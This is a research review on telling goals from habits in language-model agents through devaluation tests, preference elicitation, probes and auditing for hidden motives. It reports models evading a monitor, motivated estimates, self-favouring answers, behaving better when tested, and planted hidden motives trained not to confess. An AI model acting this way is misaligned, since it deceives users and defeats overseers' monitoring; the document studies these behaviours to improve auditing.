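Psychologists use outcome devaluation to distinguish goals from habits. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. Away from the lever, the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, classically by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer produces food, so the rat can't learn anything new from the results. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a rat that pressed to get the food should now stop, because it no longer wants the food, while a rat that pressed out of habit should carry on, because nothing has made pressing itself unattractive.

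The result depends partly on practice. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), animals with extensive training often keep pressing after the food is devalued. Pressing can therefore begin as a means to food and become a habit, and an observer who only counted presses would see no change. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that a single press can even come from both the goal and the habit.

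Experimenters could easily adapt the method to a language-model agent. Suppose an agent collects sales figures every hour for a weekly report. The experimenter makes two copies of the agent with the same history and tells one that the client has cancelled the report. The other gets an equally long message about something irrelevant. If, over many runs, the first copy stops collecting and the second doesn't, the figures were probably a means to the report. In this respect the test would be better controlled than it is with rats, which can't be copied.

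Nobody appears to have published a completed devaluation test on a language-model agent, at least among arXiv preprints. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, comes fairly close. Its agents had a goal from their system prompt but spent a phase of the task on something else. The longer that phase lasted, the further they strayed from the original goal. This resembles the effect of extra training on rats, but the goals the agents stated also drifted and generally matched their actions. An agent acting from habit would more likely state the original goal while acting against it. These agents may instead have inferred a new goal from the record of their recent actions.

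Devaluing an outcome with a message also differs from devaluing it with an illness. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which people learned to fear a face by getting a shock after seeing it, by watching someone else get one, or by being told to expect one. All three groups reacted alike when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer reacted. A tester should therefore tell some copies of the agent that the report is useless and let others learn this from experience, for instance by returning their reports unread.

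The more serious difficulty is deciding what to devalue. Lithium chloride makes the rat like the food itself less, but news of a cancelled report only removes one reason for collecting the figures. An agent that wanted the figures for their own sake, or wanted to follow an instruction nobody had withdrawn, would keep collecting them even if it had formed no habit. Stopping would therefore be good evidence that the agent was collecting the figures for the report, but continuing would be weaker evidence of habit than it is in a rat.

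### Reversing the controls

An experimenter can also change which action leads to an outcome, rather than what the outcome is worth. Swapping the effects of the fixed-habit agent's two commands, and telling the agent, should distinguish a habit of issuing "left" from a desire to be on the left. The habit would keep the probability of issuing "left" at 0.8, while the desire would lower it to 0.2.

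If the agent issues "left" in eight of the next ten trials, the probability of that particular sequence is 0.8⁸ × 0.2² if it has the habit and 0.2⁸ × 0.8² if it wants to be on the left. The first probability is 4⁶, or 4,096, times the second. If these are the only two explanations, the probability of a habit rises from 50 per cent to 99.98 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the agent understood and believed the message. If there is a 10 per cent chance that it didn't, an agent that wants to be on the left has a 10 per cent chance of behaving as before, and the odds in favour of a habit fall from 4,096 to 1 to about 10 to 1. Asking the agent first which command would move it left would help. If a correct answer reduces that chance to 1 per cent, the odds are about 98 to 1. As with a blocked route, more trials would hardly improve them.

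The result also fits a desire to issue the command "left" for its own sake. To see which explanations each test can distinguish, suppose a charger on the left might be attracting the agent. The table gives the chance that the agent issues "left" under each explanation.

| Explanation | Normal conditions | Agent learns that the charger is dead | Agent learns that the controls are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
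| Wants the charger | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Wants to be on the left | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Habit of issuing "left" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wants to issue "left" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Neither test distinguishes between the explanations in the last two rows. The experimenter could disable the command and see whether the agent tries to get it working again. We would expect this if the agent wants to issue the command, but not if it issues it out of habit. Some explanations will remain indistinguishable no matter what the experimenter does, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

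Unlike devaluation, reversing the controls can also distinguish a planner from a learner that stores a list of the outcomes that usually follow each action and looks up what those outcomes are worth now. *Predictive representations* notes that such a learner would stop pressing for devalued food just as a planner would, so the early experiments couldn't distinguish them. When the controls reverse, the learner's list is out of date and it chooses the wrong actions until it has learned a new one, whereas a planner that understands the change can adjust at once.

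In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) recommend changes of this kind for deciding whether a model is trying to deceive anyone. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely.

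Smith and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. Because the training was so narrow, Smith and colleagues expect that this was a reflex rather than a plan to conceal anything, but they say that confirming this would require further investigation. One could test it by telling the model that its reader now approves the applicants with the *worst* write-ups. A model that was planning should start praising the people it used to criticise.

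### Asking a model what it prefers

Auditors can't run such tests for every outcome a model might care about, so researchers have looked for a quicker way to list its preferences. The usual method is utility elicitation, in which they ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then fit a scale of values to its choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues brought this method to wide attention in *Utility Engineering* (2025).

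They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats an outcome's value as varying a little from one comparison to the next, around an average μ and with a spread σ. The probability of choosing A over B is then

*P*(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ converts a distance into a probability using the normal curve. If both spreads are 1 and A's average is one unit higher, the model picks A about 76 per cent of the time. If it is two units higher, the figure is 92 per cent. A fitting program looks for the averages and spreads that best match all the choices at once.

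Mazeika and colleagues found that the choices of larger models fitted such a scale better. The scales also contained preferences that developers presumably didn't intend, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others. It would be alarming if a model were ready to act on such a preference, but in this method the model gains and loses nothing by choosing. It only answers hypothetical questions, and its answers might express only a judgement about which outcome is better.

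### Whether preferred outcomes make a model try harder

According to the belief-mediated version of the action-based theory, a model that wants an outcome should be ready to work for it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* by making the outcome depend on how well a model wrote.

They began by repeating the elicitation on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were either political policies or saved lives, which varied by religion, country or animal species. They typically collected about 9,100 choices for each model and kind of outcome. The fitted scales predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had set aside, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and kind of outcome. As expected, the scales almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

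The models then entered writing competitions with essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's scale, and the other named one from the bottom third. A panel of three other models compared the two entries in each of 8,400 pairs without seeing the promised outcomes.

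To make sure the panel could detect extra effort, Zhou and Ackerman also compared prompts that differed in other ways. In one comparison, both prompts promised healthcare at a children's hospital, but one added a plea to try as hard as possible. In another, the prompt called the model either "world-class" or "skilled". In a third, one prompt promised that success would fund something harmful, and the other promised nothing.

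| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won, without ties | 95 per cent interval | Combinations of model and task with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred instead of dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea for effort added | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% | Not applicable |

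The plea lengthened the failure reports by 66 words on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either.

This is the closest thing to a devaluation test in the work on elicited preferences. The experimenters replaced an outcome the model ranked highly with one it ranked low, kept everything else the same, and found no drop in effort.

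Zhou and Ackerman can answer the objection that the models may already have been writing as well as they could, because the entries for preferred outcomes were no better than those from the plain prompt, which the plea for effort easily beat. Larger differences on the model's scale also did not reliably produce more wins, as they should have if the preferred outcomes were just not attractive enough. The tenth of pairs with the largest differences had the highest win rate, 57.3 per cent, but the rate did not rise steadily as the differences grew.

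The models may also have disbelieved the offer. A person told that a good essay will save a thousand lives would probably suspect a trick, and might not work for the reward however much they wanted it. Harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did lower the quality of the models' work, so the models evidently registered what the sponsor would fund, but this doesn't show that they believed it. Training to avoid harmful requests might make a model write worse whenever a prompt mentions a weapon, whether or not it believes the competition is real. The researchers found better evidence of belief in the models' written reasoning, which seldom expressed suspicion and much more often took the offer at face value.

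The judges also declared more than half of the pairs tied, and the percentages exclude these ties. The intervals allow for a small effect, especially in the grant abstracts, where preferred outcomes won 53.8 per cent of the time. The experiment had no human comparison group, and people might well write much the same essay for a charity they love as for one they merely tolerate. It also did not include the most capable models of the time.

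Even so, this is strong evidence against reading a fitted scale as a list of things a model will work for. A scale can predict a model's choices almost perfectly and still predict its effort poorly. But Zhou and Ackerman go too far when they conclude that such preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives". Writing better is only one way to bring about an outcome, and models seem more willing to use some of the others.

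### Preferences that do predict behaviour

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five unnamed models from two leading developers. They asked each model to choose between every pair of 72 potential donation recipients, and separately to rank 36 of them. The choices and rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then asked the models, in new conversations, which recipient a user should give money to. The advice followed the models' preferences very closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

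That is only limited evidence, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I donate to?" are nearly the same question. The models' refusals are more informative. All five were more likely to refuse to give advice about recipients they liked less, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

The models' preferences had little consistent effect on their performance. Slama and colleagues gave the models reading questions and told them that correct answers would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. In the model with the strongest pattern, accuracy was 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. In longer tasks that required software tools, no model showed a significant effect, but these tests were too small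 to detect a weak one. These performance results agree with Zhou and Ackerman's.

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reach a more positive conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five older models to rate how motivated they were to do various tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100. The models gave high scores to coding tasks and low scores to counting from one to a billion. When a model later had to pick one of two tasks and carry it out, it tended to pick the one it had scored higher. The scores also had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the work.

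But these preferences are about tasks, and the tasks differ. A model might give counting to a billion a low score because it correctly predicts that it will fail. Nahum and colleagues' analysis partly supports this reading, because a model's sense of mastery contributed to its score separately from its interest. Zhou and Ackerman avoided the problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome. When Nahum and colleagues tried to raise motivation with promises such as a $1,000 reward, the reported scores rose but the quality of the work didn't improve consistently. Telling the models that effort was pointless made their work worse, though that is close to an instruction not to try.

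The best evidence that outcomes can influence a model's behaviour comes from *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to estimate quantities that are hard to check, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would lead to a donation to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. A second version swapped the causes.

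A high estimate leads to the good donation in one version and the bad donation in the other, so a model that merely tends to guess high would give the same answer in both. Most of the models changed their answers. About 90 per cent of the estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that led to the good donation, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the bet made no difference. For GPT-5.6, the figure was 58 per cent.

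In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to secure the good donation. A summary of its reasoning shows that it started at 54 million and later said 48 million was its honest answer however the question was framed. It then kept revising its assumptions about spots per giraffe until it reached 36 million. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting a model's account of its motives, even when its statements usually match its behaviour, as they did in the goal-drift study.

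It is less clear whether the models wanted the good cause to get the money or wanted to please a user who presumably hoped it would. In a variant where the estimate decided only whether the user or the friend picked the charity, Claude models still favoured the user, but less strongly. Pleasing the user therefore probably explains part of the effect.

Betley and colleagues also measured effort directly by asking agents to send bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counting how many times each agent tried before giving up. Agents tried more times for recipients they said they liked, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This seems to conflict with the results of the writing competitions. But an agent might also give up early because it is uneasy about a recipient, without caring much whether the other recipients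 get their money. The researchers excluded runs in which the agent refused outright, but milder reluctance could still have affected the remaining runs.

The findings fit together fairly well if preferences affect a model mostly when it makes a clear decision. Choosing a number, recommending a charity, refusing and trying again are all decisions between clear options. To write a better essay for a favoured cause, the preference would have to influence hundreds of small choices with no obvious link to the cause. The difference could also be due to the models, since Betley and colleagues tested more capable ones. Giving the same models both the giraffe question and the writing competition would settle that.

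Preferences can also change with the kind of decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers in standard one-off choice tasks with their play in strategic games. The answers suggested much more concern for a partner's payoff and the environment than the play did.

### Predicting behaviour that nobody has tested

An auditor usually wants to know what a system will do in situations that no experiment has covered. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can predict this under three generous assumptions: the observer knows how well each result serves the agent's goal, the agent always picks the option it believes is best, and the agent's beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the setting where it was observed.

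In the main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. The patients come in five equally common kinds, which the observer can't tell apart. Two kinds have healthy blood pressure. A helps one of those two, and B helps both. Over all five kinds, A helps two and B helps three, so the AI prescribes B.

Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Three of the five kinds of patient never had healthy blood pressure before, so the records don't show how either treatment would affect them once they do. The AI may believe that B would now help four of the five kinds and A only one, or that A would help four and B only two. Both sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has seen and done, but the first would lead it to stay with B, as one would expect, and the second would lead it to switch to A.

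Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a choice despite this uncertainty. In the simplest case, the AI will certainly not choose A if

*P*B(healthy and helped) > *P*A(healthy and helped) + 1 − *P*(healthy)

Each probability comes from the original setting, and "healthy" means healthy blood pressure. The left side is the worst B could do in the new setting, if it helped none of the patients whose response is unknown. The right side is the best A could do, if it helped all of them. In the example, B helps at least 40 per cent of patients and A at most 80 per cent, so the observer can't rule out A.

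Suppose instead that 90 per cent of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and that B helped 90 per cent of those patients while A helped 30 per cent. B would then help at least 81 per cent of patients in the new setting and A at most 37 per cent, so the observer could be certain that the AI would not prescribe A. The strength of a test's guarantee therefore depends largely on how often the deployment conditions occurred during the test, and adding a thousand more patients from the original setting would barely strengthen it.

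The condition is exact, because whenever it fails for every alternative to A, some set of beliefs fits all the evidence and leads the AI to choose A. An auditor of a language model has a harder problem, because the goal is also unknown and the model doesn't always choose what it believes is best. The auditor may still be able to predict the model's choices if there are good reasons to think some beliefs likelier than others, but those reasons have to come from evidence other than the record of behaviour.

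### Models that notice the test

Even a test that closely resembles deployment can mislead if the model detects that it is a test. Human participants who work out what a researcher expects may behave accordingly, a problem the psychologist Martin Orne described with the term "demand characteristics". A language model may do the same, since it has been trained on many descriptions of experiments. It may also behave well only when it detects that it is being checked. On Kittle's account of dispositions, such a model really is disposed to behave well in circumstances that look like a test, but it may also be disposed to behave badly in other circumstances.

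Schulz and Scheuber propose a check for the first problem. Before running an experiment, the researcher shows its materials to models from other developers and asks them to predict the result. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. Three outside models predicted the size of both changes in a human reader, so the published result can't distinguish an anxious state from a plausible continuation of the text. The check would also be useful for devaluation by message, because any model trained on a wide range of text can predict that a sensible worker would stop collecting figures for a cancelled report.

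Researchers can check whether awareness of a test affects a model's answers by telling the model that it is being tested. Betley and colleagues added such a note to the giraffe question and related questions, and on average the models' answers became less biased. Models that recognise a test may therefore look more impartial than they are in ordinary use. If the note had made no difference, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the models might have assumed all along that they were being tested.

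Looking for suspicion in a model's reasoning is an imperfect substitute. Most models called the donation bet an attempt to manipulate them, but only the models with downloadable weights described it as a test. For the others, the researchers mostly had summaries of the reasoning, which can omit such remarks. About 5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's runs mentioned a test in the full reasoning.

The comparison works better if it uses requests that users might really make. In another of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the user is thinking of investing in an AI company and asks how likely it is that the AI bubble will burst within five years. The researchers changed only the name of the company, so nothing in any of the conversations would reveal that it was a test. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their developer, than when it was a competitor. GPT models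 showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

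## Evidence from inside the model

From behaviour alone, an auditor can't tell a system with a goal it cannot express from a system with no goal, and often can't tell a deliberate output from a tic. But an AI system's developer can also record every number the system computes while producing its output. If the disconnected agent's internal activity contained a plan to reach the cheese, an auditor might find it even though the agent never moves. If no goal lay behind a model's use of "goblin", that would be good evidence of a tic.

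A model's internal activity can reveal things that its output doesn't. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to tell a user what gender it thought they were, while its internal activity pointed strongly to "female". An unstated goal is harder to find than an unstated fact, because the auditor has to show that the model has the goal and doesn't just represent it.

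### Probes and interventions

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one piece of information from the activations. To build a probe for the position of the cheese, a researcher runs the model on thousands of prompts in which the position is known, records the activations, and trains the probe on most of the recordings. If the probe then predicts the position accurately on the remaining recordings, the activations carry information about where the cheese is.

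The model may not use the information that a probe finds inside it. A scan of someone's retina would reveal the pattern on the wallpaper in front of them, even if the wallpaper had no effect on what they did. A powerful probe can also work out an answer that the model never worked out, much as a chess player can tell who is winning a game from a list of its moves.

Researchers therefore also intervene by changing the activations and watching what the model does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of the model trained on Othello moves. When researchers changed the activity representing a black piece on one square to the activity representing a white piece, the model chose moves that suited the altered board. Another method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, if the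 prompt puts the cheese on the left, but activations copied from a run with the cheese on the right make the agent go right, those activations influence its choice.

### A maze with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in a study of gpt-oss-20b. The model saw a text picture of a square grid, 7 to 15 squares wide, and had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. All its moves were optimal in grids without inner walls, compared with 66.6 per cent in the densest mazes.

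They then added a key to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Other grids had a key but no door, and the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. About 3 per cent of its moves in these grids were suboptimal, and 75 per cent of those headed toward the key. In a third set-up, two equally short routes led to the goal, and the key lay on one. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs and reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent in matching grids without a key.

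To find out what the agent represented, the researchers recorded activations just before it began to reason about a move and again just after. They gave a probe these activations and the coordinates of a square, and trained it to classify the square as containing the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Applying the probe to every square produced a map of the grid.

The probe labelled about 70 per cent of the squares in its maps correctly, and 75.7 per cent at best. It found most goal squares but also labelled several of their neighbours as the goal, and it identified walls poorly. Its best estimate of the agent's or the goal's position was less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. A simpler probe, which could only add up weighted activations, scored 39.1 per cent in the setting where the better probe scored 75.7 per cent.

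The maps help explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the grid as the map showed it. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This reading is reasonable, but the figure needs a baseline.

One or two of the four possible moves usually shorten the route, so a fair share of the agent's mistakes would look right even on a random map. Between 61 and 87 per cent of the moves that looked wrong on the recovered map, depending on grid size, were right in reality, which suggests that the agent had better information than the probe recovered.

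Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the agent reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Routes often contain straight stretches, though, so guessing that the agent would keep going in the same direction would also beat random guessing.

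After the agent reasoned, the accuracy of the maps that probes recovered from its internal activity fell from 75 to 60 per cent. Longer plans also became harder to recover, while the next few moves became easier. The activity apparently shifted from representing the layout of the grid to representing the agent's next choice. An auditor who looked for a distant goal only at the moment of action could therefore miss it.

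The researchers also intervened on the model by patching in activations from grids where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Patching one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Patching all the layers at once always changed it, but doing that at the tokens that describe the grid is close to showing the model a different grid. The probes found information about the goal, but the interventions didn't identify an internal state that steers the agent toward it.

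### Does the agent want the key?

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. Another possible explanation is the prompt itself, which describes how keys and doors work and stresses that the agent must have the key before it can open a door. An agent that didn't notice there was no door might fetch the key as a means to the goal. This would be a mistake like Janet's when she goes to the fridge for mangoes that are on the table.

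If the agent had firmly believed it needed the key, or had strongly desired it, it should have gone to the key nearly every time, as it did when there was a door. A weak desire is harder to rule out. It would show mainly when collecting the key didn't lengthen the route, and the agent did collect the key far more often in those cases. But those grids were harder for the agent in general, and it may have favoured the route through the key for other reasons.

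Two changes to the experiment would separate the explanations.

| Explanation | The prompt states that there are no doors | A new wall blocks the direct way to the key |
|---|---|---|
| Error: thinks it needs the key | Stops going to the key | Goes round the wall |
| Desire: wants the key | Still goes to the key | Goes round the wall |
| Tic: drifts toward anything labelled "key" | Still drifts toward the key | Walks into the wall or gives up |

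The probe had no label for keys, so nobody knows how the agent represented this key. A researcher could run the probe on grids with a useless key and see whether it labels the key's square as the goal when the agent makes a detour. If it does, that would suggest the agent was treating the key as a destination, which fits a desire or an error better than a tic. For now, the most likely explanation seems to be an occasional slip prompted by the word "key".

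### Information that doesn't control the action

Okcu and colleagues found that the same model walked into walls that it correctly reported. They also measured its belief-action gap, which is how far its moves departed from what it seemed to believe and prefer. Suppose a probe indicates that the seeker is 90 per cent sure the cheese is on the left, and the cheese is worth 1 to it. Going left then has an expected value of 0.9 and going right 0.1. If the seeker goes right, the gap is 0.8. If it goes left, the gap is zero, even if the cheese turns out to be on the right.

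The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs with probes and its values with inverse reinforcement learning. After reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.47 to 0.27, but the agent's position became harder to decode. In situations outside its training data, the probe identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. Reasoning therefore seems to have made the agent's moves more consistent without giving it a more precise estimate of its position.

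The fall in the gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted one set of values to the agent's moves without reasoning and another to its moves after reasoning, and the second set predicted its moves better. Values that predict an agent's moves better also tend to make those moves look closer to the best available.

The interventions are more convincing. The researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning saying that its second-favourite move was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and did so 62.5 per cent of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its choice in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

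Changing the activations had far less effect. A probe could predict quite accurately from the last few tokens of reasoning how decided the model was. But when the researchers pushed those activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Even replacing all the activations for those tokens at one layer redirected the model at most 20.8 per cent of the time. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that the model might still use the information in ways these edits didn't reach. But an auditor can't assume that a state controls a model's behaviour just because a probe can detect it.

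The reasoning text can't fully replace internal evidence either. The researchers interrupted the model and forced it to choose, and found that it typically settled on a move about halfway through its reasoning. When the model also stated a decision in the text, it nearly always did so later, typically by more than 500 tokens.

### Searching for a planted motive

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the goal into the prompt. Auditors need to find undisclosed goals, and they can practise on models deliberately given such a goal.

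Marks and colleagues introduced such a model in 2025, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to have a hidden motivation that produces dozens of odd behaviours. For example, it puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. Someone who noticed only the chocolate might reasonably call it a tic, like the goblins. To win the exercise, an auditor must name the single motivation behind all the behaviours. In earlier rounds, the internal tools that worked did so by helping auditors trace the behaviours to the training data.

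Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder version, in which the auditor, an AI agent, had no access to that data but did have a new tool. The tool uses one copy of the model to describe an activation in writing and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The auditor found the hidden motivation in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with this tool and in less than 3 per cent without it, even when it had other internal tools. The tool clearly helped, but at least 85 per cent of attempts still failed on a model known to have a hidden motive.

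Some evidence suggests that the descriptions track states the model uses. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. Before the model began the second line, the tool's description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, edited related words to match, and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. With a strong enough change, the most common endings became "mouse" and "house", although the method worked only about half the time. The model had evidently represented the ending before writing it, and the representation influenced what it wrote.

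The descriptions can also be wrong, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether a judge model could tell. The judge chose the true description of an activation over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four false claims, it chose the true one only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. "The model wants its answers to be rated highly" would be a single claim within a description, so an auditor should treat it as a lead and check it by other means.

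Behavioural methods can still beat internal ones. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. Success rose to 58.0 per cent when a helper model wrote many varied openings for the target model to continue as plain text. No internal tool did as well, and one that pushed the target's activations toward honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders. The task also favours behavioural methods, because the right prompt will reveal a hidden behaviour, whereas an investigator may have to infer a motive from many behaviours.

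### A represented goal and a wanted one

Even a perfect description of what a model represents may not show what it wants. Suppose an auditor finds a state in the disconnected agent that marks where the cheese is. An agent that hated cheese would need the same state to avoid it, and an indifferent spectator might have it too. The same doubt applies to the maps of the maze. A simple check would be to tell the agent to avoid the goal square. If the probe still found the square equally well, it would be detecting a location relevant to the task, whether or not the agent wanted to go there.

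The state leads to commands toward the cheese in the seeker and away from it in the cheese-hater. On a functionalist or learning-based theory, a wider range of effects matters, but the state is still a desire because of its role. To specify that role, the auditor has to say what the state would lead to in various conditions. This is a claim about dispositions, but about those of one part of the agent rather than the whole.

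Researchers also fall back on dispositions when they try to build a probe for desire itself. They would need correctly labelled examples of activity in which the model wanted something and activity in which it didn't. Smith and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to building a detector for strategic deception is a lack of examples that researchers can label confidently, because the labels depend on the model's beliefs and goals, which the evidence may not settle. If researchers take the labels from behaviour, the probe will reproduce any mistakes they made in interpreting that behaviour.

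A probe-like method could easily suggest a desire that isn't there. In a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues used the same model activations to fit two sets of values. Those fitted to the model's own moves predicted its moves 45.4 per cent of the time, while those fitted to a perfect planner's moves predicted the planner's moves 96.0 per cent of the time. The activations may only indicate where the agent is, with the planner's moves supplying the information about which squares are worth reaching. The higher figure therefore doesn't establish that the model has the right desires and fails to act on them.

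### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers has the most developed programme for inferring a system's beliefs and desires from its internal activity. He wants researchers to build a "thought logger", which would use facts about the system's computation to list its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a judgement that a certain queen move will probably win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

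He accepts much of the objection. Finding the concepts "kill" and "humans" active in a system doesn't show whether it is representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the full proposition isn't enough, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one. He also acknowledges that probes work for belief-like states but don't obviously extend to goals, unless researchers have independent information about those goals.

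Chalmers answers by combining two kinds of evidence, information and use. Probes detect information, which is what a state correlates with, and interventions test use, which is how the state affects later processing and behaviour. A state that carries information about the cheese and also drives the system toward it is a much better candidate for a goal than one that only carries the information. Chalmers keeps dispositions in the account, and says that the principle behind the belief-mediated version is plausibly part of what desire is.

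This still goes beyond the behavioural approach. Donald Davidson's interpreter had only behaviour to work from, whereas David Lewis allowed his interpreter all the physical facts about a person. For an AI system, Chalmers would use the weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. Two systems with identical behaviour logs could then have different goals, and an auditor could have evidence of the difference.

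The programme works well for the disconnected agent. Without reconnecting anything, an auditor could change the state that represents the cheese's position and see whether the agent's commands change to match. If the damage reached the command system itself, the auditor could still check whether the state shaped the agent's planning.

Weather Watchers are harder to test because they issue no commands that an intervention could change. In an artificial Weather Watcher, researchers could look for an internal state that ranks snow above rain, then connect the system to a simple set of controls and see whether that state guides its choices. If it does, that would give some independent support to the claim that Wendy, the Weather Watcher who favours snow, has a disposition to bring it about. It would not settle whether her attitude was a desire or a wish, since that depends on whether an attitude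 can be a desire just by shaping other thoughts.

Ideally, the log would show a tic as an action with no goal behind it. But in the chess example, the log records the goal of making the queen move, then the move itself. A logger that did this for every action would list "say 'goblin'" as a goal whenever the model said "goblin", which is the greedy explanation that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about. To avoid this, the logger should count a state as a goal only if that state would lead the system to try something else when the usual action was blocked or stopped working.

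An empty log would also be weak evidence that the model had no goal, because current methods miss so much. A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended: they break a model's activity into a small number of active features from a very large set, and researchers then work out what each feature represents. One feature in a Claude model is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that this doesn't show that the model has flattery as a goal, or even that it has the concept of flattery, because the feature may only mark a trait.

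Amplifying a feature is not enough to tell a goal from a tic. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude talked about the bridge obsessively, much as a person with a verbal tic might. A better test for the goblins would be to amplify the relevant feature and forbid the word "goblin". If the model then found quite different ways to bring up such creatures, the feature would be working like a goal. If it only mentioned gremlins more often, the feature would look like the source of a tic.
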